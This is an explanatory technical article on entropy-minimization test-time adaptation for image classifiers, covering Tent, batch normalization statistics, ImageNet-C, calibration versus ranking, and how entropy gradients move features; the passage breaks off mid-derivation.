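# Why prediction entropy stops tracking accuracy under severe or semantic distribution shift

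## Prediction entropy and how a model adapts to unlabeled test data

An image classifier is a program, now almost always a neural network, that takes an image and outputs a probability for each class in a fixed list. Engineers train it on a large set of labeled images, then run it on new ones. The new images often differ from the training images because ice forms on a camera lens, a hospital buys a different scanner, or a user uploads a drawing when the training set held only photographs. This difference between training and test data is called a distribution shift, and it usually lowers accuracy.

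Retraining would require labels for the new images, which most deployments don't have when the images come in. Test-time adaptation instead updates a trained model on the unlabeled test data it has to classify. The model before any update is the source model, and its accuracy on the shifted data is the source accuracy. One common form of test-time adaptation is entropy minimization, which adjusts the model to make its predictions more confident. This has raised accuracy on blurred, noisy and foggy images but lowered it on other data. The outcome depends largely on whether the model's confident predictions are also its correct ones.

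### How entropy measures confidence

The entropy of a prediction measures how evenly the model spreads its probability over the classes. For probabilities p₁ to p_C over C classes, the formula that Claude Shannon introduced in 1948 is

H = −(p₁ ln p₁ + p₂ ln p₂ + … + p_C ln p_C)

Entropy computed with the natural logarithm is measured in nats. For a prediction over three classes with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the three terms are 0.31, 0.36 and 0.23, which sum to an entropy of 0.90 nats. If the probabilities are 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01, the entropy is 0.11 nats. Entropy is zero when a single class holds all the probability, and it is highest when all classes are equally likely. The maximum is ln C for C classes, which is 1.10 nats for three classes and 6.91 nats for a thousand. An entropy of 0.90 nats is close to the maximum in a three-class problem but quite low in a thousand-class problem,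 so any cutoff between "confident" and "unconfident" has to take the number of classes into account.

Entropy can be computed on unlabeled data because its formula does not include the true label. For the same reason, low entropy does not mathematically guarantee accuracy. A prediction that gives "heron" a probability of 0.98 has the same low entropy whether the picture shows a heron or a tractor. Any connection between entropy and accuracy depends on the particular model and data, and it can weaken or disappear when the data change.

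### Normalization layers

Entropy minimization usually changes only the normalization layers, which are a small part of the network. An image passes through a network as a stack of channels, each a grid of numbers that record where some pattern occurs. A normalization layer turns each number x into γ(x − μ)/σ + β. The mean μ and standard deviation σ are statistics that the layer computes from data. The scale γ and shift β are parameters that the network learns during training, with one pair for each channel. *Group Normalization* (Wu and He, 2018) shows with one formula that the common variants differ only in which numbers share a mean and standard deviation. Batch normalization pools the values of one channel across all the images in a batch. Layer normalization pools all the channels of a single image, and group normalization pools a subset of those channels.

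Batch normalization is thus the only one of these variants in which the output for one image can depend on the other images processed with it. Ioffe and Szegedy (2015), in *Batch Normalization*, accepted that dependence during training but wanted a trained model to give the same output for the same image every time. After training, their layer therefore uses stored statistics collected from the training data. They added a learned scale γ and shift β, which can undo the normalization, because standardizing every channel could otherwise restrict what the layer can represent.

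*Improving robustness against common corruptions by covariate shift adaptation* (Schneider, Rusak and colleagues, 2020) explains why stored statistics work poorly when the data shift. Noise or fog changes the typical values in a channel, so the stored mean and standard deviation no longer match them, and the later layers receive inputs outside the range they were trained on. Schneider and colleagues recomputed the statistics on the test images, which requires no labels and changes no learned parameters. *Evaluating Prediction-Time Batch Normalization for Robustness under Covariate Shift* (2020) proposed the same correction at about the same time. The batch has to be large enough to estimate the statistics well. For a ResNet-50, a standard 50-layer network, Schneider and colleagues needed about 8 test images before the new statistics worked better than the stored ones, and 16 to 32 images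 gave most of the benefit.

Models with layer normalization don't need this correction. In *Layer Normalization*, Ba, Kiros and Hinton (2016) designed the layer to perform the same computation in training and testing, using one input at a time, so it stores no statistics that could go out of date. Maharana, Mishra and colleagues (2026) point out in *Continual Test-Time Adaptation in Computer Vision* that vision transformers, which rely on layer normalization, gain nothing from re-estimated batch statistics for this reason. Gradient descent can still adjust the scales and shifts in these layers.

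### Tent, step by step

*Tent* (Wang, Shelhamer and colleagues, 2020), short for "test entropy", made entropy minimization a standard tool at test time. Given a batch-normalized model and a stream of test images, it combines re-estimated normalization statistics with a gradient step on the prediction entropy.

1. Before any test image arrives, Tent discards the stored means and standard deviations of every normalization layer. It freezes all parameters except the scales and shifts.
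2. A batch of test images comes in (64 at a time in the ImageNet experiments). As the images pass through the network, each layer computes its mean and standard deviation on that batch and normalizes with them.
3. The network outputs class probabilities for each image. These are the predictions that the user receives and that count towards the measured accuracy.
4. Tent averages the entropy of the predictions over the batch, computes how that average would change with each scale and shift, and takes one gradient step in the direction that lowers it.
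5. The adjusted scales and shifts stay in place for the next batch, and the cycle repeats from step 2.

The update comes too late to affect predictions on the batch that produced it. It can help or harm predictions on later batches, and the effects of successive updates accumulate until the model is reset. Wang and colleagues also tested an offline version, which updates the model on the whole test set before making its final predictions.

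Wang and colleagues updated only the scales and shifts, which make up less than 1% of the model's parameters. In this setting, the trained parameters are all that remains of the training data, and changing them freely could move the model away from what it learned. When they updated every parameter, the result never improved on the source model. When they updated only the last layer, accuracy rose at first and then declined with further optimization. The scales and shifts can still have a large effect on the predictions, because each scale multiplies an entire channel and the adjustments compound from layer to layer.

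For a single image, the quickest way to reach zero entropy is to assign all the probability to the class that is already most probable, which teaches the model nothing. Wang and colleagues expected batching to rule out this trivial solution. All images in a batch share the same scales and shifts, so a step has to lower the average entropy of many different images at once and cannot simply sharpen each prediction separately. This argument is plausible, but it does not rule out collapse, in which the model confidently assigns every image to the same class. A collapsed model also has zero entropy on every batch, and adaptation does sometimes produce one.

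### ImageNet-C and the original result

Tent made its name on ImageNet-C, a benchmark that Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, built from ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. They took the 50,000 validation images and applied 15 types of corruption to them by algorithm. The types fall into four categories:

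| Category | Corruptions |
|---|---|
| Noise | Gaussian, shot, impulse |
| Blur | defocus, frosted glass, motion, zoom |
| Weather | snow, frost, fog, brightness |
| Digital | contrast, elastic distortion, pixelation, JPEG compression |

Most of the 15 corruptions in ImageNet-C imitate flaws that occur in real images. Gaussian noise appears in low light, and impulse noise can result from bit errors. Each corruption comes at five severity levels, from 1 (weakest) to 5 (strongest), which gives 75 test conditions and 3.75 million images. Hendrycks and Dietterich asked researchers not to train on the corruptions, so that the benchmark would measure how well a model handles corruptions that were not in its training data. An ordinary ResNet-50 misclassifies 23.9% of the clean images. For quicker experiments, researchers use CIFAR-10-C and CIFAR-100-C, which apply the same 15 corruptions to small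 images in 10 and 100 classes.

On ImageNet-C, averaged over all corruptions and severity levels, the unadapted ResNet-50 that Schneider and colleagues tested had an error of 60.8%. In the experiments of Wang and colleagues, re-estimating the statistics alone gave 49.9%, Tent gave 44.0%, and its offline version gave 42.3%. Tent was the best method on the benchmark at the time, ahead of one that trained the network on adversarial noise (50.2%), and it did not change the training procedure. It now serves as a baseline and a starting point for later methods. In the original experiments, Tent brought no improvement on ImageNetV2, a test set that repeats ImageNet's collection procedure with new photographs, and it increased the error of a handwritten-digit classifier tested on photographed house numbers.

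About two thirds of the drop from 60.8% to 44.0% comes from re-estimating the batch normalization statistics, which doesn't involve entropy. Guha Majumdar and Saha (2026), in *When Test-Time Adaptation Helps, Harms, or Becomes Inactive*, re-tested Tent on all 75 conditions of CIFAR-10-C and found that the statistics accounted for an even larger share of the improvement. At severity 5, the source model classified 56.5% of the images correctly, the same model with re-estimated statistics 79.6%, and Tent 81.4%. Comparing Tent with the source model can therefore greatly overstate the effect of entropy minimization. For a model with batch normalization, the informative comparison is between Tent and the same model with only its statistics re-estimated.

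Guha Majumdar and Saha also found that each adaptation method they tried was less accurate than the source model on six or seven of the 75 conditions. Nearly all of these were mild changes in brightness, fog or contrast on which the source model was already at least 90% accurate. Re-estimating the statistics alone lowered accuracy on mostly the same conditions, so the entropy step is probably not the main cause of the drop.

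Tent's original 44.0% error is an average over five severity levels, whereas many later studies, including *Towards Reliable Test-Time Adaptation* (2025), test only at severity 5. Errors are higher at that level, so they are not directly comparable with Tent's figure.

### Corruption shift and semantic shift

The corruptions in ImageNet-C are examples of corruption shift, a change in image quality that leaves the content unchanged. A foggy photograph of a lighthouse still shows a lighthouse. This description fits less well at severity 5, the highest level. *SwordBench* (2026), a benchmark for methods that edit a model's internal representations, excludes that level on the grounds that the damage often hides the object.

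Semantic shift, in the broad sense, is a change in what the images show or how they depict it, including new styles, changed backgrounds and unknown classes. The images can be perfectly sharp, and the problem is in the features that the network learned to use. The literature often uses the term more narrowly. Maharana and colleagues reserve it for classes absent from training, and *Mitigating the ID-OOD Tradeoff in Open-Set Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) counts a change of style as covariate shift, the general term for a change in the inputs that leaves the task the same.

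The usual test for new styles is ImageNet-R, which *The Many Faces of Robustness* (2020) introduced. It contains 30,000 renditions of objects from 200 ImageNet classes, such as cartoons, embroidery, origami and sculptures. These differ greatly from the training data because ImageNet's annotators were told to collect "photos only, no painting, no drawings", according to *Towards Robustness of Neural Networks* (2021). *What Drives Test-Time Adaptation for CLIP?* (2026) notes that the drawings in ImageNet-Sketch keep the shape of the object but lose most of the color and texture.

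Fresh statistics help much less here than they do against corruption. On ImageNet-R, Schneider and colleagues lowered the error of a ResNet-50 from 63.8% to 59.9%, a gain of 3.9 points, compared with 11.5 on ImageNet-C. On ImageNet-A, a set of unmodified photographs on which such networks perform at chance level, the error stayed above 99%. They concluded that corrupted images still contain the features the network relies on, and that the network can use them again once the statistics are corrected. For ImageNet-A, they attributed the main problem to the learned features, which correcting means and standard deviations will not repair.

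Changed backgrounds are easiest to study in Waterbirds, an artificial dataset in which photographs of birds are pasted onto scenes of land or water and the model has to tell waterbirds from landbirds. *Just Train Twice* (2021) describes a training set in which 95% of the birds of each type appear on the matching background, and a test set in which each type is split evenly between the two backgrounds. Background is then a spurious feature, because it correlated with the label in training but no longer does. A model that used only the background would be right 95% of the time in training and 50% of the time in the test, and the drop could not be detected from the quality of the images.

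With unknown classes, the test stream includes objects that belong to none of the classes the model can predict. The probabilities must still add up to one over the known classes, so the top prediction is wrong however low the entropy. Ideally, the prediction for such an image would be uncertain, so that a system could set the image aside. *Unified Entropy Optimization for Open-Set Test-Time Adaptation* (2024) found that entropy minimization instead forces confident predictions on these images and makes it harder to tell known classes from unknown ones. Its method minimizes entropy only on images that appear to belong to a known class and maximizes it on the rest. *Uncertainty-Aware Prototype Learning for Open-Set Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) studies the harder and more realistic stream in which known and unknown objects arrive together and both suffer from degraded image quality.

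## Why low entropy goes with correct predictions under mild corruption

Wang and colleagues chose entropy as Tent's objective because confident predictions are, on the whole, more often correct. Discussions of entropy minimization often run together three claims:

- Within a dataset, predictions with lower entropy are more often right.
- Across datasets, average entropy rises with error.
- Lowering a model's entropy raises its accuracy.

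The within-dataset and across-dataset claims are correlations, so checking them takes only a fixed model and labeled data. The claim about lowering entropy is causal, so testing it means changing the model and measuring accuracy before and after. The correlations don't imply the causal claim. A student's most confident exam answers may well be right, but becoming more confident in the others won't correct them.

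Wang and colleagues supported each correlation with a plot of results on CIFAR-100-C. The first shows that predictions with lower entropy have a lower error rate. The second shows that entropy and loss both rise as the corruption gets stronger, with a strong rank correlation between them. They concluded that entropy can estimate the size of a shift without labels. The loss on an image is −ln p, where p is the probability that the model gave to the true class, so unlike the error rate, it also grows when wrong predictions become more confident. Neither plot shows what happens when an update lowers entropy.

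Later work supports the across-dataset claim on corrupted images, at least for averages. In *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?*, Kalita and Singh (2026) estimated accuracy on corrupted CIFAR-10 images from confidence alone. One method chooses a confidence threshold so that, on labeled clean data, the share of predictions above it equals the accuracy. The share above the same threshold on the corrupted data is the accuracy estimate, which was off by 4.9 percentage points on average. Using the average confidence as the estimate gave an error of 9.1 points.

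It is harder to tell from confidence whether a single image is corrupted. *Possibilistic Predictive Uncertainty for Deep Learning* (2026) reports how well an ordinary network's top probability separates corrupted CIFAR-10 images from clean ones. The area under the precision-recall curve is 56 at severity 1 and 75 at severity 5. Guessing would score about 50 if there were as many corrupted images as clean ones. So at severity 1, the confidence of one prediction contains very little information about whether the image is corrupted.

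### Testing whether confidence ranks predictions

The simplest test of the within-dataset claim is to divide the predictions into entropy intervals and compute the accuracy in each. If the claim holds, accuracy falls from one interval to the next as entropy rises. The result depends somewhat on the interval boundaries, and the accuracy estimate is noisy for an interval with few images.

A risk-coverage curve avoids the intervals by accepting predictions one at a time, from lowest entropy to highest. Coverage is the share of predictions accepted, and risk is the error rate among them. At full coverage, the risk equals the model's overall error. If entropy were unrelated to correctness, the curve would be roughly flat at that level. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (Rabanser and Papernot, 2025) describes the opposite extreme, a perfect ordering in which every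 correct prediction comes before every wrong one. For a model with accuracy a, the risk is then zero up to coverage a, and 1 − a/c at any higher coverage c. With this ordering, a model with 80% accuracy would make no errors in the first 80% of its predictions and reach a risk of 11% at 90% coverage.

On clean data, low-entropy predictions are rarely wrong. In *ShiftGuard* (Gogulapati, 2026), an 18-layer ResNet trained on CIFAR-10 misclassified 708 of the 10,000 test images. Of those errors, 700 were in the higher-entropy half of the predictions. The other 8 were among the 5,000 lower-entropy predictions, an error rate of 0.16%.

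Here, the area under the ROC curve (AUROC) is the probability that a randomly chosen correct prediction has lower entropy than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. A value of 0.5 is chance, and 1 means that every correct prediction has lower entropy than every wrong one. The network in Gogulapati's experiment reached 0.923, both with entropy and with the top probability. AUROC does not depend on the proportion of predictions that are correct, so a high value does not mean that most low-entropy predictions are right.

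### Ranking and calibration

Calibration concerns the probabilities themselves, whereas risk-coverage curves and AUROC depend only on the order of the predictions. A model is calibrated if 80% of the predictions it makes with 80% confidence are correct, and likewise at every other confidence level. The usual measure is the expected calibration error, which groups predictions by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and averages the gaps, weighted by group size. Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, caution that the choice of groups can affect the result and that the measure is sensitive to small test sets.

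A model can rank its predictions well and still be badly calibrated. If it gave 98% confidence to every correct prediction and 97% to every wrong one, its ranking would be perfect but its probabilities would be nearly useless. A two-class model that gives 50% to everything and is right half the time is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't distinguish correct predictions from wrong ones. Gogulapati's network ranks well but is mildly overconfident, with an average confidence of 98.1% and an accuracy of 92.4% on 1,000 held-out images.

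Methods that repair calibration therefore often leave the ranking of predictions unchanged. Rabanser and Papernot point out that if an adjustment always maps higher confidence to higher confidence, the same predictions are accepted at each coverage. Temperature scaling, the most common repair, divides the logits (the raw scores that the network converts into probabilities) by a constant. With more than two classes, this can reorder some images, but the effect is small. In Rabanser and Papernot's CIFAR-100 experiments, temperature scaling improved calibration but left the distance from the perfect ordering largely unchanged.

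The same distinction appears in medical imaging, where *CRS-Bench* (2026) found that image corruption can damage a model's probabilities while the model still separates the diagnostic classes well. Across 43 combinations of model and dataset, damage to the probabilities and damage to class separation had a correlation of only 0.63. However, the AUROC in this study measures how well a model separates the classes, not how well it separates right predictions from wrong ones.

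### What corruption does to each

Kalita and Singh measured how well top probability and entropy separate right from wrong predictions in 14 publicly released CIFAR-10 networks. On clean images, top probability had an AUROC of 0.920. On CIFAR-10-C, across all severity levels and 19 corruption types (the standard 15 plus four extra), the AUROC was 0.835 for top probability and 0.837 for entropy. The ranking is clearly worse under corruption but still far from chance.

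The four noise corruptions did the most damage, with average confidence exceeding accuracy by 38 percentage points. The margin (the gap between the two largest logits) ranked predictions as well as the top probability on clean images, but under noise its AUROC was only 0.753. Rabanser and Papernot found that accuracy on CIFAR-10-C falls further below what a perfect ordering would give as the corruption gets stronger. In *Quantile Adaptive Temperature Scaling for Confidence Calibration* (2026), calibration error on CIFAR-100-C rose steadily with severity for every method tested, including those designed to reduce it.

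An AUROC pooled over many corruptions can overstate how well entropy ranks correct predictions against wrong ones within each corruption. Movahhedrad, Hasani Balyani and Mousavi Davoudi (2026), in *When Does an AUROC Comparison Survive a Change in Population Mix?*, explain that a pooled AUROC also compares predictions across groups, such as a correct prediction in fog with a wrong one under noise. Suppose a model is 90% accurate in fog, always with low entropy, and 10% accurate under noise, always with high entropy, and entropy ranks predictions randomly within each corruption. The AUROC is 0.5 for each corruption alone but 0.90 for the two together. The pooled value then reflects the across-dataset correlation and is not evidence of a within-dataset one. Accuracy on ImageNet-C varies enough for this to matter. In the experiments of Movahhedrad and colleagues, a ResNet-50's error ranged from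 24.7% under the weakest brightness change to 93.0% under the strongest impulse noise. The same mixing may contribute to Tent's entropy-error plot and to the CIFAR-10-C averages. The noise figure is less susceptible because the four noise types are similar, although their severity levels still differ.

For Tent, the ranking that counts is the one after the normalization statistics have changed, because Tent computes entropy from those predictions. Re-estimating the statistics can alter calibration a great deal. Tan, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainty-Calibrated Test-Time Model Adaptation without Forgetting*, measured both accuracy and expected calibration error for a ResNet-50 on ImageNet-C at severity 5:

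| Corruption | Source accuracy | Source calibration error | Accuracy, new statistics | Calibration error, new statistics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 1.8% | 16.6 | 15.8% | 1.1 |
| Defocus blur | 18.2% | 1.8 | 18.7% | 3.0 |
| Snow | 14.0% | 25.3 | 35.8% | 1.1 |
| Brightness | 58.7% | 2.3 | 65.9% | 1.4 |
| Average of all 15 | 17.9% | 12.6 | 33.7% | 2.7 |

With new statistics, the model is still wrong on two thirds of the images, but its confidence is correspondingly low. The defocus row shows that low accuracy and poor calibration do not always go together, even in the source model.

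On CIFAR-10-C, Guha Majumdar and Saha found that adaptation raised accuracy by 26 to 28 points under noise but only 5 under weather corruptions, even though Kalita and Singh's source models ranked their errors poorly under noise. A possible reason is that most of the gain under noise, as noted earlier, comes from the new statistics rather than the entropy step. A poor ranking in the source model therefore does not by itself predict that adaptation will fail.

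Nearly all of these measurements come from synthetic corruptions. Roschewitz and colleagues warn that findings on them may not hold for realistic shifts, such as a new scanner or hospital. On clean satellite images, *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) found that more accurate models were usually also better at giving their wrong predictions lower confidence than their correct ones (a rank correlation of about 0.73). Under cloud and sensor noise, this correlation disappeared and in some cases reversed, falling as low as −0.53. A model chosen for its accuracy may therefore be unsuitable if the user also needs informative confidence scores.

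### Why a small disturbance keeps the order

A result that Kalita and Singh prove about logits helps to explain why the ranking survives mild corruption. For a disturbance to change the predicted class, the winning logit has to fall relative to a rival by at least the margin between them. If Δ is the list of changes in all the logits and ‖Δ‖ is its length (the square root of the sum of squares), this requires

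margin ≤ √2 · ‖Δ‖

The inequality also applies in reverse, from the corrupted image to the clean one. If corruption has changed the predicted class, the margin on the corrupted image is also at most √2 · ‖Δ‖. When the disturbance is small, any new error therefore has a small margin, so the top two classes are nearly tied and entropy stays high. Predictions with large margins are the same as on the clean image, where such predictions are mostly correct. When the disturbance is large, the bound is too loose to rule out confident new errors.

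Kalita and Singh also measured how far six mild changes, including a two-degree rotation, slight noise and JPEG compression, move the logits. Among images with similar margins, the size of the movement predicted errors barely better than chance (AUROC 0.515). The logits moved by similar amounts for right and wrong predictions, and the predictions that changed class were mostly those with small margins.

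A toy model shows how the order can survive even when the confidence is badly wrong. It is an illustration, not a measurement. Two equally common classes, A and B, differ in a single feature x. Its values scatter around +1 for class A and around −1 for class B, with normally distributed noise of standard deviation 1. A model that has learned these distributions exactly has the logit

((x + 1)² − (x − 1)²) / 2 = 2x

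It gives class A the probability 1/(1 + e^(−2x)), predicts A whenever x is positive, and is right 84% of the time. Now a corruption doubles the standard deviation of the noise to 2 while the model stays the same. Accuracy drops to 69%. The correct logit for the noisier data is x/2, a quarter of the one the model uses, so the model is overconfident at every value of x except zero:

| Feature value x | Model's confidence | Entropy (nats) | Chance of being right before corruption | Chance of being right after corruption |
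|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 73% | 0.58 | 73% | 56% |
| 1 | 88% | 0.37 | 88% | 62% |
| 2 | 98% | 0.09 | 98% | 73% |

The confidence is inflated, but predictions further from zero still have lower entropy and are still more often right. Before the corruption, the more confident half of the predictions is 96% accurate and the other half is 72% accurate. Afterwards, the figures are 79% and 59%. Temperature scaling with a constant of 4 would fully restore calibration here without changing the images' order by entropy.

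The across-dataset claim, by contrast, fails in this example. Noisier data contain more extreme values of x, for which the model's predictions are more confident, so its average entropy falls from 0.36 to 0.26 nats while its error nearly doubles. If a corruption instead moves the class averages closer together, to +0.5 and −0.5, and leaves the noise unchanged, accuracy is again 69% but average entropy rises to 0.43 nats. Lower-entropy predictions are still more likely to be correct in this case. Real corruptions probably do some of both, weakening the features the network relies on and adding irrelevant variation that raises its confidence. That would be consistent with both the rise in entropy on CIFAR-100-C and the large overconfidence under noise.

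In both versions of the toy model, the feature still points to the right class and zero is still the best decision threshold. Lower-entropy predictions are no longer guaranteed to be more accurate if the corruption shifts both classes in the same direction, and they become less accurate than higher-entropy ones if the feature comes to indicate the opposite class.

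## What minimizing entropy does to predictions and features

Entropy minimization raises the probability of whichever class already has the most. For a misclassified image, this makes the model more confident in the wrong class. Accuracy can still rise, because all images share the adjusted scales and shifts, so a step computed on one image changes the predictions for others. A short calculation gives the effect on a single prediction, but the effect on other images is harder to derive, and most of what researchers know about it comes from experiments.

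### The gradient for each class

A network converts its logits z₁ to z_C into probabilities with the softmax function, which makes p_k proportional to e^(z_k). If the logit z_k rises slightly, p_k grows at the rate p_k(1 − p_k), and every other probability p_j shrinks at the rate p_j·p_k. The derivative of −p ln p is −(ln p + 1), so the entropy changes at the rate

∂H/∂z_k = −p_k(ln p_k + 1) + p_k · Σ_j p_j(ln p_j + 1)

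The sum on the right equals 1 − H, which leaves

∂H/∂z_k = −p_k(ln p_k + H)

*Local Margin Restoration for Test-Time Adaptation of Vision-Language Models* (2026) derives the same formula and notes that the gradient reaches all classes, not only the leading ones.

Gradient descent moves each logit against its gradient, in proportion to p_k(ln p_k + H). A logit therefore rises if its probability is above e^(−H) and falls if it is below. Unless all classes are tied, the most probable class is always above this threshold, and its logit rises most. For the earlier example of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, with an entropy of 0.90 nats, the threshold is 0.41:

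| Probability | ln p + H | Change in logit (step size 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | +0.39 | +0.23 |
| 0.3 | −0.31 | −0.09 |
| 0.1 | −1.40 | −0.14 |

The new probabilities are 0.68, 0.24 and 0.08, and the entropy falls to 0.81 nats. If the image belongs to the class that started at 0.3, its loss rises from 1.20 to 1.41.

With many classes, several logits can rise at once. Suppose a model gives 30% to a wrong class, 10% to the right one and 3% to each of twenty others. The entropy is 2.70 nats and the threshold is just under 7%, so the logit of the right class rises by 0.04. But the logit of the wrong class rises by 0.45, so the probability of the right class falls. The more probable of two classes above the threshold always gains more. If each image had its own logits, adjusted separately, small steps that reduce entropy would never correct an error. *Improving Entropy-Based Test-Time Adaptation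 from a Clustering View* (2023) also proves that descent raises the largest probability, assuming that all the others fall when it rises.

### Moderate confidence gives the strongest push

For two classes, the formula simplifies. If the predicted class has probability p, its logit rises in proportion to

p(1 − p) · ln(p / (1 − p))

The logarithm is zero at p = 0.5, where neither class leads, and the factor 1 − p shrinks to zero as p approaches 1. In between, the push peaks near p = 0.82, as Mummadi, Rambach and colleagues (2021) point out in *Test-Time Adaptation to Distribution Shift by Confidence Maximization and Input Transformation*. They compare it with the push from a hard pseudo-label, which treats the predicted class as certain and raises its logit in proportion to 1 − p:

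| Probability of predicted class | Push from entropy | Push from hard pseudo-label |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| 0.82 | 0.22 | 0.18 |
| 0.95 | 0.14 | 0.05 |
| 0.99 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| 0.999 | 0.007 | 0.001 |

A prediction made with 82% confidence, whether right or wrong, thus produces a gradient about five times as large as one made with 99% confidence, and over thirty times as large as one made with 99.9%. Mummadi and colleagues consider this a defect because the most confident predictions are usually the most reliable but contribute almost nothing. The problem grows during adaptation, as more predictions become nearly certain and the less confident ones dominate the gradient.

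The peak at 0.82 is specific to two classes. If a model with a thousand classes spreads the remaining probability evenly over the other 999, the push is strongest at p = 0.57. The change in the parameters also depends on how strongly an image's logits respond to the scales and shifts, which varies by image.

### Pseudo-labels that change with every step

In pseudo-labeling, one copy of a model, the teacher, predicts a label for each image, and another copy, the student, trains on those labels as if they were correct. The labels can be hard (the top class only) or soft (all the teacher's probabilities). In *If your data distribution shifts, use self-learning*, Rusak, Schneider and colleagues (2021) describe entropy minimization as soft pseudo-labeling with an instantly updated teacher, so the teacher and student are always the same network.

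If the soft labels t_k stay fixed during a step, the gradient for the student's logit z_k is p_k − t_k. This is zero when the student equals the teacher, so an identical copy would learn nothing. Entropy minimization also differentiates through the labels, and its entire gradient comes from that part. Each step shifts the labels toward the classes that the model already favors. Because the teacher updates instantly, the shifted labels are the targets for the next step, and an error introduced by one update affects them immediately.

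Frequent updates nevertheless worked well for Rusak and colleagues. They adapted a ResNet-50 to the four corruptions that ImageNet-C sets aside for tuning and measured mean corruption error, which divides a model's error by that of AlexNet, an older network, before averaging. The unadapted model scored 69.5. Their variant of pseudo-labeling, which uses hard labels and a loss that is less sensitive to wrong ones, scored 54.0 with a fixed teacher, 49.7 with a teacher updated after each pass through the data, and 49.2 with one updated after every step. Entropy minimization scored 50.0 on the same corruptions.

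### Adapting without the correct images

Press, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2024) tested in *The Entropy Enigma* whether correct, confident predictions supply the useful part of the gradient. If they do, removing them should ruin adaptation. The researchers divided ImageNet-C images with Gaussian noise at severity 3 into an adaptation set and a held-out set, then made seven reduced copies of the adaptation set. Each copy left out the images whose true label was among the model's k most probable classes before adaptation, with a different k for each copy, from 1 to 50. At k = 1, only misclassified images remained. They ran Tent on each copy for 1,000 iterations and measured accuracy on the held-out images every ten iterations.

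| Images removed from the adaptation set | Gain in held-out accuracy (points) |
|---|---|
| None | 12.38 |
| All that the model classified correctly | 10.50 |
| All with the true label in the top ten | 7.88 |

The correctly classified images made up 45% of the data and had an average entropy of 1.85 nats, compared with 2.84 for the whole set. The initially misclassified images must therefore have averaged about 3.65 nats. Adapting to only these images, where most predictions were unconfident, still produced 85% of the full gain. When Press and colleagues removed images by entropy instead of correctness, discarding many low-entropy images also had little effect.

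This rules out the simplest explanation of Tent's success, that the gain comes entirely from correct predictions and wrong ones only reduce it. Correct predictions may still contribute, since the gain was smaller without them, although the reduced sets also contained fewer images. The model misclassified all the adaptation images at the start, but as it improved, it probably began to classify some of them correctly, and those then provided correct pseudo-labels. If Press and colleagues measured the starting accuracy with the stored normalization statistics, part of each gain would also come from re-estimating those statistics.

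The experiment covers a single corruption of medium strength, on which the model was right nearly half the time. On ImageNet-A, Rusak and colleagues' pseudo-labeling method raised the accuracy of a ResNet-50 from 0% to 0.13%, where guessing would give 0.1%. In both cases, the model started out wrong on every adaptation image. But Press and colleagues had removed the correctly classified images from a set on which the model worked moderately well, so the remaining images still had a lot in common with images it could classify.

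Results with confidence thresholds are further evidence that less confident predictions can be useful. When Rusak and colleagues restricted their method to predictions above 90% confidence, its mean corruption error rose from 49.7 to 51.8. With ordinary hard pseudo-labels, however, a 50% threshold lowered the error from 53.8 to 51.9, and a 90% threshold lowered it to 52.4. So the value of an uncertain prediction depends on the loss as well as the data.

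### Features tighten into clusters, then drift

Press and colleagues explain their result by how the images' features change. An image's features are the list of numbers that the network passes to its final layer, which turns them into logits. These numbers place the image at a point in feature space, which the final layer divides into regions, one for each class. Tent does not update the final layer, so the boundaries between regions stay fixed while the points move.

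Entropy is highest near the decision boundaries, so minimizing it moves points away from them. Nielen, Ambekar and colleagues (2026) add in *Entropy Minimization without Model Collapse* that entropy varies continuously across the feature space, so neighboring images receive similar gradients. Adaptation therefore tends to move groups of similar images together rather than correcting each one separately.

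To follow the groups, Press and colleagues ran Tent on a ResNet-50 for 50,000 iterations on ImageNet-C and two similar sets of corrupted images. They limited the analysis to 16 broad classes because many of ImageNet's thousand classes closely resemble one another. At each stage they divided the points into 16 clusters with k-means, which assigns each point to the nearest of k centers, moves each center to the average of its points, and repeats until the assignments stop changing. They then computed two measures.

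The Silhouette score measures how compact and well separated the clusters are. For each point, let a be its average distance to the other points in its cluster and b its average distance to the points in the nearest other cluster. The point's score is

(b − a) / max(a, b)

which ranges from −1 to 1. A point with a = 2 and b = 5 scores 0.6. The Silhouette score of the whole set is the average over all points.

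The shift distance measures how far the clusters are from the clean images of each class. Press and colleagues averaged the features of the clean ImageNet validation images in each class, then paired every cluster center with one of these class averages to minimize the average distance within pairs. The shift distance is that minimum average.

In nearly all runs, accuracy rose and then fell, with the turning point depending on the data. The Silhouette score increased in over 98% of cases, both before and after accuracy peaked. While accuracy was rising, larger increases in the Silhouette score went with larger gains in accuracy (a correlation of 0.70), and the shift distance hardly changed or shrank. Once accuracy was falling, the shift distance grew, and larger increases in this distance went with larger losses in accuracy (a correlation of −0.79). On this account, tighter clusters help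 as long as they stay close to the training classes. Later the clusters keep tightening, but they drift into parts of the feature space where the final layer no longer assigns them the right labels.

Neither measure uses the labels of the test images. A compact cluster that mixes herons and cranes has a high Silhouette score, and if misclassified herons cluster close to the class average for cranes, the shift distance is small even though the predictions are wrong. The correlations also come only from corrupted images. They describe how adaptation usually proceeds on those images, but they do not prove that the drift causes the loss of accuracy.

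Press and colleagues connect this behavior to expectation-maximization, a standard clustering algorithm that alternates between assigning points to clusters and refitting the clusters to their points. In entropy minimization, the model's predictions correspond to the assignments and the gradient step corresponds to the refitting. The parallel is loose because entropy minimization also moves the points, which stay fixed in ordinary clustering. In a small simulation with movable points, they found that well-placed initial centers led to the correct clusters. When they displaced the initial centers, the points formed good clusters at first but later settled into clusters that mixed the classes.

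### How a wrong prediction can help other images

A linear classifier with two classes, +1 and −1, shows how an error can lead to a useful update. The classifier multiplies an image's features v by weights θ to get a single logit a = θ·v, and predicts +1 if a is positive and −1 if it is negative. Here a equals ln(p/(1 − p)), where p is the probability of class +1, so a gradient step on the entropy changes the weights by

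Δθ = η · p(1 − p) · a · v

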